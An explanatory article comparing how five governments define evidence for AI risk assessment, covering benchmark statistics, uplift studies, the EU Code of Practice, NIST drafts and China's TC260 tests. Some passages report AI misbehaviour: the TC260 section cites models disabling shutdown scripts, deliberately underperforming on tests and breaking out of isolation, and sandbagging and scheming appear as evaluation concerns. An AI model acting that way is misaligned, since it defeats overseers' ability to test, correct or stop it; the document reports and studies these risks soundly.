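# What governments mean by scientifically grounded AI risk assessment: China, Japan, the EU, the UK and the US compared

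## Risk assessment, evidence and the official documents of five governments

A risk assessment is a structured judgment of what harm something could cause, how likely that harm is and how severe it would be. Governments have used such assessments for decades to make decisions about drugs, food additives, chemicals and aircraft. More recently they have tried to apply them to artificial intelligence, especially the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. China, Japan, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all have official documents on the subject, and officials in all five say their policy rests on science or evidence. In practice they mean different things by this. They differ on which findings count, who has to produce them and what to do about harms that nobody has seen yet.

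### How a risk assessment works

To assess a new sweetener, toxicologists feed it to rats at several doses and look for the highest dose at which the animals show no ill effect. In an invented example, that dose is 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. By convention, the toxicologists divide it by 100, with a factor of ten because people may be more sensitive than rats and another ten because some people are more sensitive than others. This gives a daily limit of 5 milligrams per kilogram, or 300 milligrams for a 60-kilogram adult. They then estimate how much of the sweetener people would consume. The regulator can approve it if even heavy consumers would stay under the limit. Otherwise, the regulator can refuse approval or allow the sweetener only in some foods.

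An AI model might, for example, help someone without training in biology to produce a dangerous pathogen. An uplift study can test for this by comparing how well people do a task with and without the model. The developer can combine the result with other tests and expert opinion to estimate how likely and how bad an attack would be, and then decide whether to release the model.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 code for developers of general-purpose models, follows roughly this path. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers who sign the Code list the risks, write scenarios, test the model, estimate likelihood and severity, and compare the results with risk tiers they defined beforehand. They also apply a safety margin, much as toxicologists do, which must allow for abilities that surface only after the assessment, tests that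 failed to draw out what the model can do, and safeguards that users get around.

Developers here choose and justify their own tiers and margins instead of applying a factor of 100. Toxicologists can draw on a long record of comparing effects in animals with effects in people. Nobody yet has a comparable record linking a model's test results to harm in the world, so a lot depends on the rules about evidence.

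### Four terms

An *evidence standard* is a rule about which kinds of findings count in a risk assessment and what quality they must have. A food regulator might accept animal studies only from laboratories that follow set procedures, and disregard letters from customers. For AI, the evidence that might count includes test scores, experiments with human participants, incident reports and forecasts.

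The *burden of proof* determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Under American food law, the maker of a new additive has to show that it is safe before selling it, unless experts already generally recognise it as safe. With a dietary supplement, the government has to prove the product unsafe to take it off the shelves. The same doubt about safety would therefore keep an additive off the market but not a supplement.

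The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be before a decision may rest on it. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely than not. For food additives, US regulators require a reasonable certainty of no harm. A government can set the standard of proof separately from the burden of proof. For example, it could put the burden on AI developers but accept very weak evidence from them.

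A *speculative harm* is one that people infer from theory, trends or tests but that nobody has yet observed. Food regulators routinely act on harms that are speculative in this sense, such as a risk of cancer in humans inferred from cancers seen only in rats, although some people use the word dismissively. Critics and defenders of acting on speculative harms also disagree about which harms have already been observed. If a model breaks out of a test environment without causing damage, some will count that as a harm and others only as a sign of a future one.

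A government's position on one of these points is a poor guide to its position on the others. The EU and the US, for instance, have similar ideas about useful tests. The Code's methods include benchmarks (standardised sets of test tasks), adversarial testing and uplift studies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance on benchmarks and on uplift studies, the latter in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

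The EU and US documents differ on the burden of proof. Developers who sign the Code commit to proceeding with a model only after judging its risks acceptable, so serious doubt counts against release. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), explicitly gives agencies no authority to create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models, so under that order a developer with the same doubt remains free to release.

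They also differ on speculative harm. Signatories of the Code must define at least one tier of risk that no model has reached yet, and must estimate when their models will pass the highest tier reached to date. The US government's testing centre, CAISSI, has a narrower brief. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its national security evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It is hard to tell how narrow this is in practice, because the page has no definition of "demonstrable" and a laboratory test can demonstrate a dangerous capability long before anyone comes to harm.

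*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), is closer to the EU in the harms it considers but closer to the US in what it demands of developers. TC260's experts warn that AI shows signs of improving itself, and that humans may be unable to control the speed or direction of that improvement. They cite industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse when they recognised a test, and broke out of isolation into real outside systems. But the framework is not legally binding on developers.

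### Which documents bind and which advise

The EU has the most detailed binding law of the five. Its AI Act took effect in August 2024 and sorts AI applications into four tiers, from minimal to unacceptable risk (Al-Maamari, 2025, *Between Innovation and Oversight*). Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, and the heaviest apply to models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Those duties began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

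The Code of Practice is voluntary, but a developer that declines to sign it must show another way of meeting the same legal duties. A developer that ignores a voluntary American guide has no such obligation.

In the US, the executive orders bind federal agencies but not developers. Executive Order 14409 directed several departments to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. CAISI is mandated to conduct unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements with developers. Of these two streams of official evidence, outsiders can hope to inspect only the unclassified one.

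NIST's technical guidance is voluntary as well, and much of it came out as drafts:

- Its best-known text, the AI Risk Management Framework, dates from 2023. In slides of March 2026, NIST (2026) listed among its tasks a revision of the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.
- A draft on benchmarks, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced, was open for comment until 31 March 2026.
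- A report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) covers statistical models for test results and their uncertainty.
- In August 2026 NIST (2026) asked for comments on a further draft, on building AI evaluations.
- The draft on uplift studies followed on 24 November 2026, with comments due by 22 February.

A separate document deals with incidents during training and testing. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for organisations whose AI agents work on long tasks with little supervision. (CISA is the federal cybersecurity agency.)

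China combines a binding regulation with non-binding texts. The Interim Measures for generative AI services have applied since August 2023. Al-Maamari notes that they require generated content to follow the "Core Socialist Values" and to avoid disrupting the economic or social order. "Risk" in this regulation therefore includes political content, which has no real counterpart in the American or European documents. A national standard on basic security requirements, GB/T 45654-2025, supplies the technical detail; the "T" in its number marks it as recommended. TC260 released the newest of the Chinese texts, Framework 3.0, on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). Earlier versions appeared in 2024 and 2025. The Cyberspace Administration also led the drafting of the Interim Measures, so the framework may indicate what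 future binding rules will contain.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 mostly gives tasks to the government. Companies that use or develop AI have a duty to cooperate with official measures, but the Act has no penalties. The Cabinet adopted the AI Basic Plan, which sets out policy under the Act, in December 2025. The Japan AI Safety Institute provides practical advice on testing through its guides on evaluation and on red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

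The UK relies on policy papers. Al-Maamari describes its approach as flexible and sector-specific, with existing regulators, such as those for finance and medicines, adapting the rules to their own industries. He also reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, worries that this approach may not fully cover advanced systems. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, publishes methods and findings that developers may use or ignore.

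| Government | Document | Issuer | Date | Legal force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act | European Parliament and Council | In force since August 2024; general-purpose duties since August 2025 | Binding | AI systems by risk tier; general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk |
| EU | Code of Practice | Independent experts, for the Commission | July 2025 | Voluntary route to meeting binding duties | General-purpose models; the safety chapter only for systemic risk |
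| US | Executive Order 14409 | The President; text in the Federal Register | June 2026 | Binds agencies; voluntary for developers | Models with advanced cyber capabilities |
| US | CAISSI mandate | Commerce Department and NIST | June 2025; wording changed in 2026 | Instructions to the centre; voluntary for developers | Commercial AI systems, American and foreign |
| US | AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | January 2023 | Voluntary | AI systems in general |
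| US | Guides on benchmarks, statistics, evaluation design and uplift | NIST | 2026, several as drafts | Voluntary | Mainly language models |
| US | Key practices on incidents | NIST, NSA and CISA | October 2026 | Voluntary | AI agents in training and evaluation |
| China | Interim Measures for generative AI services | Cyberspace Administration and six other bodies | In force since August 2023 | Binding | Generative services for the public in mainland China |
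| China | Basic security requirements, GB/T 45654-2025 | National standards authorities | In force since November 2025 | Recommended standard | Generative AI services |
| China | Framework 3.0 | TC260 | September 2026 | Non-binding | AI models, applications and agents |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | The Diet (parliament) | Fully in force since September 2025 | Binding, without penalties | AI in general, with no threshold |
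| Japan | AI Basic Plan | The Cabinet | December 2025 | Government policy | AI in general |
| Japan | Guides on evaluation and red teaming | Japan AI Safety Institute | First editions September 2024 | Advisory | Systems that use large language models |
| UK | *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | March 2023 | Policy paper | AI in all sectors, through existing regulators |
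| UK | Evaluation methods and findings | AISI | Since 2024 | Advisory | The most advanced models |

Most of the detail about evidence is in non-binding documents. The EU comes closest to an exception, because the Code ties its detailed methods to developers' mandatory duties.

### Changing names

The American testing centre has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it was signing documents as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

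The 2025 name change had some substance. Carvao (2025) saw it as a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The new mandate partly supports this reading, since it assigned the centre to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. But it also kept the testing of dangerous capabilities, so some safety work continued after "safety" was dropped from the name. The 2026 change looks like little more than relabelling, because the mandate on NIST's page repeats the 2025 text almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

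"SI" stands for "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that tells federal agencies to use "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026), existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being.

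The order defines superintelligence by borrowing the definition of AI in federal law. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes that definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans define. A spam filter meets this definition, whereas the AI industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that goes well beyond human abilities. An American guide to "SI evaluation" is therefore a guide to AI evaluation, and a foreign official who reads it as concerning only some future superhuman system will misunderstand its scope.

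The British institute also changed its name, from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute, in February 2025, but kept the initials AISI. The Japanese institute uses the same initials, so "AISI" in documents from 2024 can mean the American, British or Japanese body.

### Why the EU stands beside four countries

The EU has the role for general-purpose models that national governments have elsewhere, although it is not a state. The AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states. The Commission can request information about a general-purpose model, demand access to it or have it recalled. A developer who wants to know what evidence France or Germany will expect about such a model therefore has to look mainly to the EU.

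The EU and the US are not fully comparable here, because the AI Act leaves national security to the member states, while national security risks are central to CAISI's mandate. Some of the apparent difference in attitude may just reflect what each has the power to examine.

### Professed policy and practice

An official document is good evidence of what a government professes but weaker evidence of what it does. The order on "super intelligence" is a harmless example, because anyone can check compliance by reading. Giella found that officials had mostly complied, but that a State Department page on a flagship "Super Intelligence" effort still used "AI" four times further down. NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), was last updated the day after the order and still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". If practice lags behind the text on something this easy to verify, it could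 well lag on the quality of a confidential safety test.

Detailed laws can leave the same gap. Al-Maamari cites a study in which the appliedAI Institute for Europe classed 18% of more than 100 AI systems as high-risk under the AI Act and 42% as low-risk, but could not classify the other 40%. He also cautions that enforcement depends on national regulators with unequal capacities, and that translations of Chinese policy texts can lose legal nuance. TC260 reduced the translation problem for Framework 3.0 by including an English version in the same document. There is no comparable remedy for the NSA's classified benchmarks, because outsiders can read the order that created them but can't see the threshold or how strictly officials apply it.

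## What makes a test result scientific evidence

Suppose a developer gives a new model 200 questions about laboratory work with viruses, and the model answers 150 correctly. The developer could treat the 75% score as a fact about those 200 questions, an estimate of how the model would do on similar questions, or a sign of how much the model would help someone in a real laboratory. Governments mostly want to know how much it would help in a real laboratory, which takes by far the most evidence to establish. Officials in the EU, the US, the UK and Japan have published guidance on drawing such conclusions from test scores. They agree on much of the science and differ more in how specific their guidance is and whether developers have to follow any of it.

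### What a score of 75% establishes

Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same question, and it answers 150 of 200 test questions correctly. A second run would produce the same result, so the 75% score has no sampling error as a measure of performance on those 200 questions. In *New Report*, which announces the February 2026 publication AI 800-3, NIST calls this *benchmark accuracy*. It uses *generalized accuracy* for performance across the larger set of similar questions, of which the 200 are only a sample.

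A score of 75% on 200 questions would have been somewhat different with another sample of questions. For a proportion p measured on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), which in this case is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 3.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the estimated score on all similar questions ranges from about 69% to 81%.

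Suppose a rule attaches consequences to a score above 72%. The model scored above 72% on this test, but that does not establish that it would do so on similar questions in general. A model whose generalized accuracy was exactly 72% would get 150 or more right on nearly one such test in five. Asking the same 200 questions ten more times would not help, since a stable model would repeat its answers. At the same success rate, the developer would need about 800 questions in total before the bottom of the interval rose above 72%.

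Comparisons between models have the same problem. Suppose a second stable model gets 140 questions right. The two models disagree on 40 questions, of which the first gets 25 right and the second gets 15. The first model is exactly five points better on this test, but the interval for the difference on similar questions runs from about −1 to +11 points, so the second model might be just as good. NIST makes this point about GPQA-Diamond, a widely used set of 198 difficult science questions, where two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

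Models often give different answers to the same question on different runs, which adds a second source of error. Many evaluators always estimate uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation of the scores across questions by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's statisticians show that this gives a valid confidence interval for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the interval is too wide because the formula counts differences between questions as chance variation, even though the questions are fixed.

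They also demonstrate a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer equals the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. A model with ability 1.5 would answer a question of difficulty 0.4 correctly 75% of the time, and a question of difficulty 2.0 only 38% of the time. Evaluators estimate the abilities and difficulties together from many models' answers. The method usually gives narrower intervals but requires extra assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data.

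NIST applied the method to 22 models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Perhaps different questions are hard for people and for models, or perhaps the labels were wrong for people too. Either way, a developer can't assume that a model has expert ability just because it correctly answered questions labelled as expert level.

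The interval from 69% to 81% also assumes that the 200 questions resemble a random sample of all similar questions. Test writers rarely choose questions at random. They write the ones they can think of and prefer those they can grade, and statistical modelling can't remove this limitation.

### Validity and reproducibility

A test can measure the wrong thing even if its questions are a perfectly random sample. A test has *construct validity* if it measures what its makers say it measures. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on the US testing centre's research blog, gives the example of developers who claim that a model has mathematical reasoning when they have measured its accuracy at answering maths problems. The post adds that many evaluations lack a precise statement of what was measured, and that many lack a human baseline. Without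 a baseline, readers can't tell whether the 75% on virology is above or below what trained virologists would score.

The EU has turned concerns of this sort into commitments. Under Appendix 3 of the Safety and Security chapter of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), developers who sign must ensure that their model evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. (The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.) The glossary defines all three:

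- Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting, with no flaws of method that could undermine them. A developer might show this with large enough samples, repeated runs under varied conditions, or steps to keep test questions out of the training data. Without those steps, a model might get its 150 right answers from memory.
- External validity means that the results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. A developer might document how the test environment differs from real use, for instance that the model had no internet access in the test although its users will have it.
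- Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A developer might show this through peer review, through a successful repeat by an independent party, or by securely giving the AI Office enough of the data and code.

Under the last option, a result can count as reproducible even if the public cannot check it. This seems hard to avoid for tests of weapons knowledge, because publishing the questions could cause harm.

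These methods are examples without numerical thresholds, so it is unclear, for instance, whether 200 questions would count as "large enough sample sizes". The provisions on people and resources are much more specific. Evaluators should have a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, or have designed a recognised evaluation method, or have worked in the field for three years. At least 20 business days of evaluation is appropriate for most risks and methods. The team needs suitable access to the model, including where appropriate the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough computing power for long runs and repeats. In most cases the developer must also bring in qualified outside evaluators who don't depend on it financially. These provisions may matter most in practice, because an official can count days and check CVs far more easily than judge external validity.

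The three quality requirements can also conflict. Testing a model as an agent on live websites is realistic, but nobody can repeat the test exactly because the websites change. A fixed list of questions is easy to repeat, but it is less informative about real use and more likely to leak into training data. The Code has no rule for which requirement should take priority.

American officials also use the word "reproducible", but at least one large agency means something different by it. *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025), a plan from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), defines reproducibility as independent researchers testing a hypothesis by several methods and consistently reaching results that agree. NIH uses "replicability" for repeating the same experiment under the same conditions, which is close to what Europeans who follow the Code call reproducibility. A developer who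 reran its virology test with the same code and got 75% again would meet the European definition, but to meet NIH's it would still need further evidence, such as a laboratory study that supported the result. An international agreement that required "reproducible" results without defining the word would hide a large disagreement.

The difference between benchmark and generalized accuracy also matters for the Code. A developer may skip parts of the process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on suitable benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The Code calls for a safety margin wide enough to account for measurement error, but it doesn't specify which kind of accuracy the scores should represent. On a 200-question benchmark, a model could score a point lower than the old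 one and still be several points better on similar questions.

### Elicitation and the "state of the art"

A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. *Elicitation* is the work of bringing out a model's abilities, for example by giving it tools, more time to reason, better instructions or extra training. A determined attacker would do this work, and it might raise a model's score on virology questions from 40% with plain prompts to 75%.

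Signatories of the Code must therefore use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art. Their testers must match the skill of the attackers in the relevant risk scenario and give the model the tools it is likely to have in normal use. They must also minimise the risk of *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does worse on a test. The techniques they use to check whether safeguards hold up under attack must also be at least state of the art.

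The glossary defines state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology that "goes beyond best practice". Best practice is what the developers of the most capable models accept among themselves as working best. The higher standard is presumably meant to prevent a handful of companies from making a weak method sufficient just by agreeing on it.

Someone still has to decide which methods are state of the art. If a university group publishes a fine-tuning method that raises models' scores on dangerous biology tasks by 20 points, a developer that relied on prompting the month before may now be behind. But the developer could reasonably reply that one paper on two small models proves little. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that neither the AI Act nor the Code specifies how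 to determine what counts as state of the art, how to settle competing claims or when new evidence should change what regulators expect.

*Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) is an account by The Future Society, a think tank, of a memo it co-wrote. The memo argues that the wider community of experts should establish the state of the art through scientific discussion. It proposes three criteria drawn from EU legal precedent: a measure should be technically feasible, proportionate in its burden and open to independent scrutiny. In the process The Future Society describes, anyone could submit a method, and the AI Office would assess it with help from a scientific panel. A public register would list the current state of the art, with restricted access to sensitive details.

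This would help with the question of who decides. It would be less helpful in the example above, because the AI Office couldn't use feasibility, proportionality and openness to scrutiny to work out how many models a method must work on before every developer has to adopt it. Openness to scrutiny is also difficult here, because a good method for drawing out a model's knowledge of pathogens could also help someone misuse that knowledge. The Future Society allows for partial disclosure in such cases, which makes the method harder for outsiders to verify.

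Under the current Code, the developer first decides which best practice or state-of-the-art method to use. It must record its reasons and give the record to the AI Office if asked. In practice, the "state of the art" requirement is therefore partly a duty to give reasons, and its strictness depends on how critically the AI Office reads them.

### American guidance on benchmarks

NIST's draft AI 800-2, from January 2026, covers many of the same topics for automated benchmarks, but as voluntary advice. It starts with defining what the evaluator wants to find out and choosing a benchmark that could show it, then covers running the test and finding bugs in it, and ends with analysis and reporting. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or independently test AI systems, and acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. The *NAAIMES Best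 Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, links to the draft in its guidance on automated evaluations, so the draft already has some reach outside the US.

Much of the American draft concerns small choices that can affect a test result. A grading program may mark a correct answer wrong because the model wrote "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2", and a small change in the wording of a prompt can change the score. The evaluator also has to balance comparability against elicitation, which means getting the best performance from each model. Using identical prompts and tools makes the comparison fair, but may underestimate a model that needs different ones. A result produced that way could be acceptable under the American draft and still fall short of the elicitation that the EU expects.

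In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers mainly criticize the draft for concentrating on accuracy and neglecting reliability. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and found that the same agent often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on the next. Many agents handled technical faults well, such as a service timing out, but did worse when the researchers rephrased an instruction without changing its meaning. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only a little. Newer models may be different, but the distinction between accuracy and reliability would still apply to them.

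An average score does not show how consistent, predictable or severe an agent's failures are. Two agents may both score 70% on 100 tasks, but one may fail the same 30 every time, so its users can learn to avoid them, while the other fails a different 30 on each run. The researchers want evaluators to report how much results vary between runs, how well a model predicts its own failures and how severe those failures are. They also want NIST to treat the release of transcripts, the full records of what an agent did, as a precondition for meaningful safety evaluation. In a customer service benchmark, transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation, which the final scores could not show.

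The argument works less well for misuse. Unlike a bank, which wants an agent to succeed every time, an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt at a hacking task has an independent 10% chance of working, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one success. Low reliability would be a good reason not to deploy such an agent as an assistant, but only weak evidence that it is harmless. NIST's draft allows for this by noting that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best-case or worst-case behaviour instead of the average.

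A second NIST draft, AI 200-2 of August 2026, goes further towards letting evaluators design their own tests. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it offers a four-stage method for building assessments around an organisation's own objectives, as an alternative to using the same tests for everyone. This suits a company choosing a product, but makes it harder for a government to compare two companies' results.

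### Uplift studies

Uplift studies come closer to showing what would happen in a real laboratory, because they measure what people achieve. Researchers usually assign volunteers at random to a group that may use the model or to a control group that has, for instance, only internet search. Both groups attempt the same task. Because the assignment is random, researchers can attribute a large enough difference in success to the model rather than to, say, the volunteers' prior training.

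Trials with human participants are expensive, which limits their size. Suppose 20 volunteers have access to a model and 20 do not. Eight of the first group and five of the second complete a laboratory task. The apparent uplift is 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −14 to +44, so the result is compatible with both no effect and a very large one. If the true success rates were 40% and 25%, researchers would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A finding of "no significant uplift" from a small study therefore provides very little evidence about whether a model is safe.

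Larger samples don't solve the other problems. Developers may release a better model while the study is still running. Search engines now include AI answers, so the control group may also be using AI. Novices may use a model badly at first and well after a month of practice. Researchers also can't ask volunteers to make a real pathogen, so they substitute a harmless organism or a single step of the process, and then have to argue that success with the substitute would carry over to the real task. This is again a question of external and construct validity, which randomisation doesn't address.

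Keller and colleagues listed how to measure uplift in realistic biological laboratory work among their field's open questions. NIST's draft on the subject, SP 2400-801, is still a proposal. A developer that relies on an uplift study under the EU's Code must meet general requirements for validity and reproducibility, while its American competitor may consult the NIST draft but need not follow it.

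### The "gold standard science" order

The American drafts belong to a wider policy on federal science. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which sets nine criteria for the science that federal agencies conduct and use. The science should be:

- reproducible
- transparent
- open about error and uncertainty
- collaborative and interdisciplinary
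- sceptical of its own findings and assumptions
- structured so that evidence could prove its hypotheses false
- subject to unbiased peer review
- willing to accept negative results as useful
- free of conflicts of interest

NIST uses the same language. It presented AI 800-2 as a contribution to "gold-standard science", and Keller and colleagues open their post by calling for gold-standard measurement of AI. Few scientists would dispute the order's criteria, several of which closely match the Code, but many objected to how they are enforced. The order makes a senior appointee in each agency responsible for handling alleged violations, so a political appointee could overrule the agency's own researchers on what the evidence shows.

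The order binds federal agencies, so it doesn't require developers that test their own models to avoid conflicts of interest or seek peer review. The EU's voluntary Code is stricter with companies, at least on conflicts of interest, because it provides for outside evaluators. US agencies must publish the data and analyses behind influential findings, with exceptions for national security and confidential business information. Those exceptions could cover much of the government's testing of advanced models.

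One provision of the order that bears directly on AI risk says agency staff must be transparent about how likely their assumptions and scenarios are. They should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" only where the law requires it or where they are otherwise pertinent to the agency's action. The order gives the example of a climate scenario that assumes people will burn more coal by the end of the century than estimates suggest is recoverable.

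It is unclear how this would apply to AI, because the order doesn't define "highly unlikely" numerically and "otherwise pertinent" is a broad exception. An official could argue that a one-in-a-thousand chance of an AI-assisted pandemic is pertinent because the harm would be so large, while a sceptical superior could call the same scenario overly precautionary. Such a probability is also much harder to estimate for AI than for coal, because AI has no equivalent of geological surveys. The provision is consistent with the American testing centre's focus on "demonstrable risks", although it doesn't forbid studying other risks.

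By contrast, The Future Society's memo on the EU's state of the art invokes the precautionary principle to argue for stricter measures, including costlier ones, when a risk is high or poorly understood. Under the American order, officials need a justification before they rely on a cautious assumption. The two texts also differ in scope, since the memo is a proposal from outside experts about what developers should do, while the order concerns how agencies decide.

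### British methods and a Japanese checklist

The UK has no counterpart to Appendix 3 or to the gold standard order. AISI influences evidence standards mainly through the methods it publishes, and its statistical methods are close to NIST's. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), by AISI researchers, describes a way of analysing test results that accounts for how tasks are grouped. The method is designed partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which are common when each agent task is long and expensive to run.

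Suppose a model solves three of four cryptography tasks and six of 16 other hacking tasks. Its raw success rate in cryptography is 75%, based on only four tasks. The AISI method would move the estimate partway towards the overall rate of 45%, by an amount that depends on how much the groups seem to differ, and would report a range of plausible values instead of a single figure. The technique belongs to the same family as NIST's mixed models, so British and American statisticians could probably understand each other's results easily.

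AISI staff have also criticised weak evidence for risks that their own institute takes seriously. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The paper argues that researchers in both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes and were too quick to attribute human traits to their subjects. It recommends clear hypotheses and proper control conditions. For example, an evaluator who finds that a model lied in one test should check whether it still lies when the instructions no longer hint at lying.

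Outsiders cannot always check AISI's own findings. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) reported that models answered more than 600 chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctoral training. The institute kept the questions private, for good security reasons, and identified the five models only by colours, so readers had to take the result on trust. When the government set up the institute in 2023, it stated that the tests were not meant to designate any system as safe. British test results are therefore evidence for others to use in making decisions, and the published methods don't specify how good that evidence has to be.

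Japan's guidance is broader and less technical. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024) lists ten things to check in a system built on a large language model:

- control of toxic output
- prevention of misinformation, disinformation and manipulation
- fairness and inclusion
- high-risk and unintended uses
- privacy
- security
- explainability
- robustness
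- data quality
- verifiability

The institute describes possible risks, a goal and sample questions for the evaluator for each item. To assess robustness, an evaluator would check whether the system's output stays stable when the input is unexpected. For verifiability, the evaluator would check whether the organisation can examine its system afterwards, which requires records of how it built and used the system.

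The Japanese guide specifies what an evaluator should look at, but not how good the evidence must be. It sets no minimum sample size, required confidence interval or passing score. A company could follow it by testing robustness with 20 prompts or with 20,000. This flexibility is probably deliberate, because the guide has to serve hospitals and online shops as well as developers of large models, and they need different tests. But knowing that a system was evaluated under the guide reveals little about the system unless the company publishes what it did. China's standard for generative AI services, by contrast, sets fixed tests and numerical pass marks.

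## China's fixed tests, pass marks and risk grades

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China normally has to file it with the authorities and include a safety assessment. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003, set out detailed rules for the assessment in February 2024. China's market regulator (SAMR) and standards administration (SAC) followed in April 2025 with a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft both texts, and DeepSeek worked on the 2025 standard, so large developers presumably find the tests workable.

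### The questions and the pass marks

Both texts list 31 risks in five groups:

- eight under the heading of "socialist core values": subversion of state power, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information, and anything else the law prohibits
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender or age
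- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or breach of privacy
- two that matter mainly for services such as medical or financial information: grossly inaccurate answers, and answers that don't help the user

The developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Each risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the developer can choose the topics of the remaining 870 or more.

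A tester asks the model at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank, and a person reads the answers. An answer fails if it contains any of the 31 risks. Software also checks a sample of at least 1,000, using keyword lists and classification models (programs trained to sort content into categories). At least 90% of the answers must pass in each check.

Two more tests measure refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, such as a request for terrorist propaganda, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second test prevents developers from passing with a model that refuses everything.

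Training data also have pass marks. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, the developer checks a sample and must not collect from it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The developer repeats the check after collection and then samples the training data as a whole.

| Test | TC260-003 (February 2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 | Place in the 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
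| Illegal or unhealthy content in a data source | At most 5% | At most 5% | Main text |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items in total; 96% must pass | 4,000 items for each type of data; 96% must pass | Appendix B |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the total; 98% must pass | 10% of each type of data; 98% must pass | Appendix B |
| Size of the main question bank | 2,000 (recommended) | 2,000 | Appendix B |
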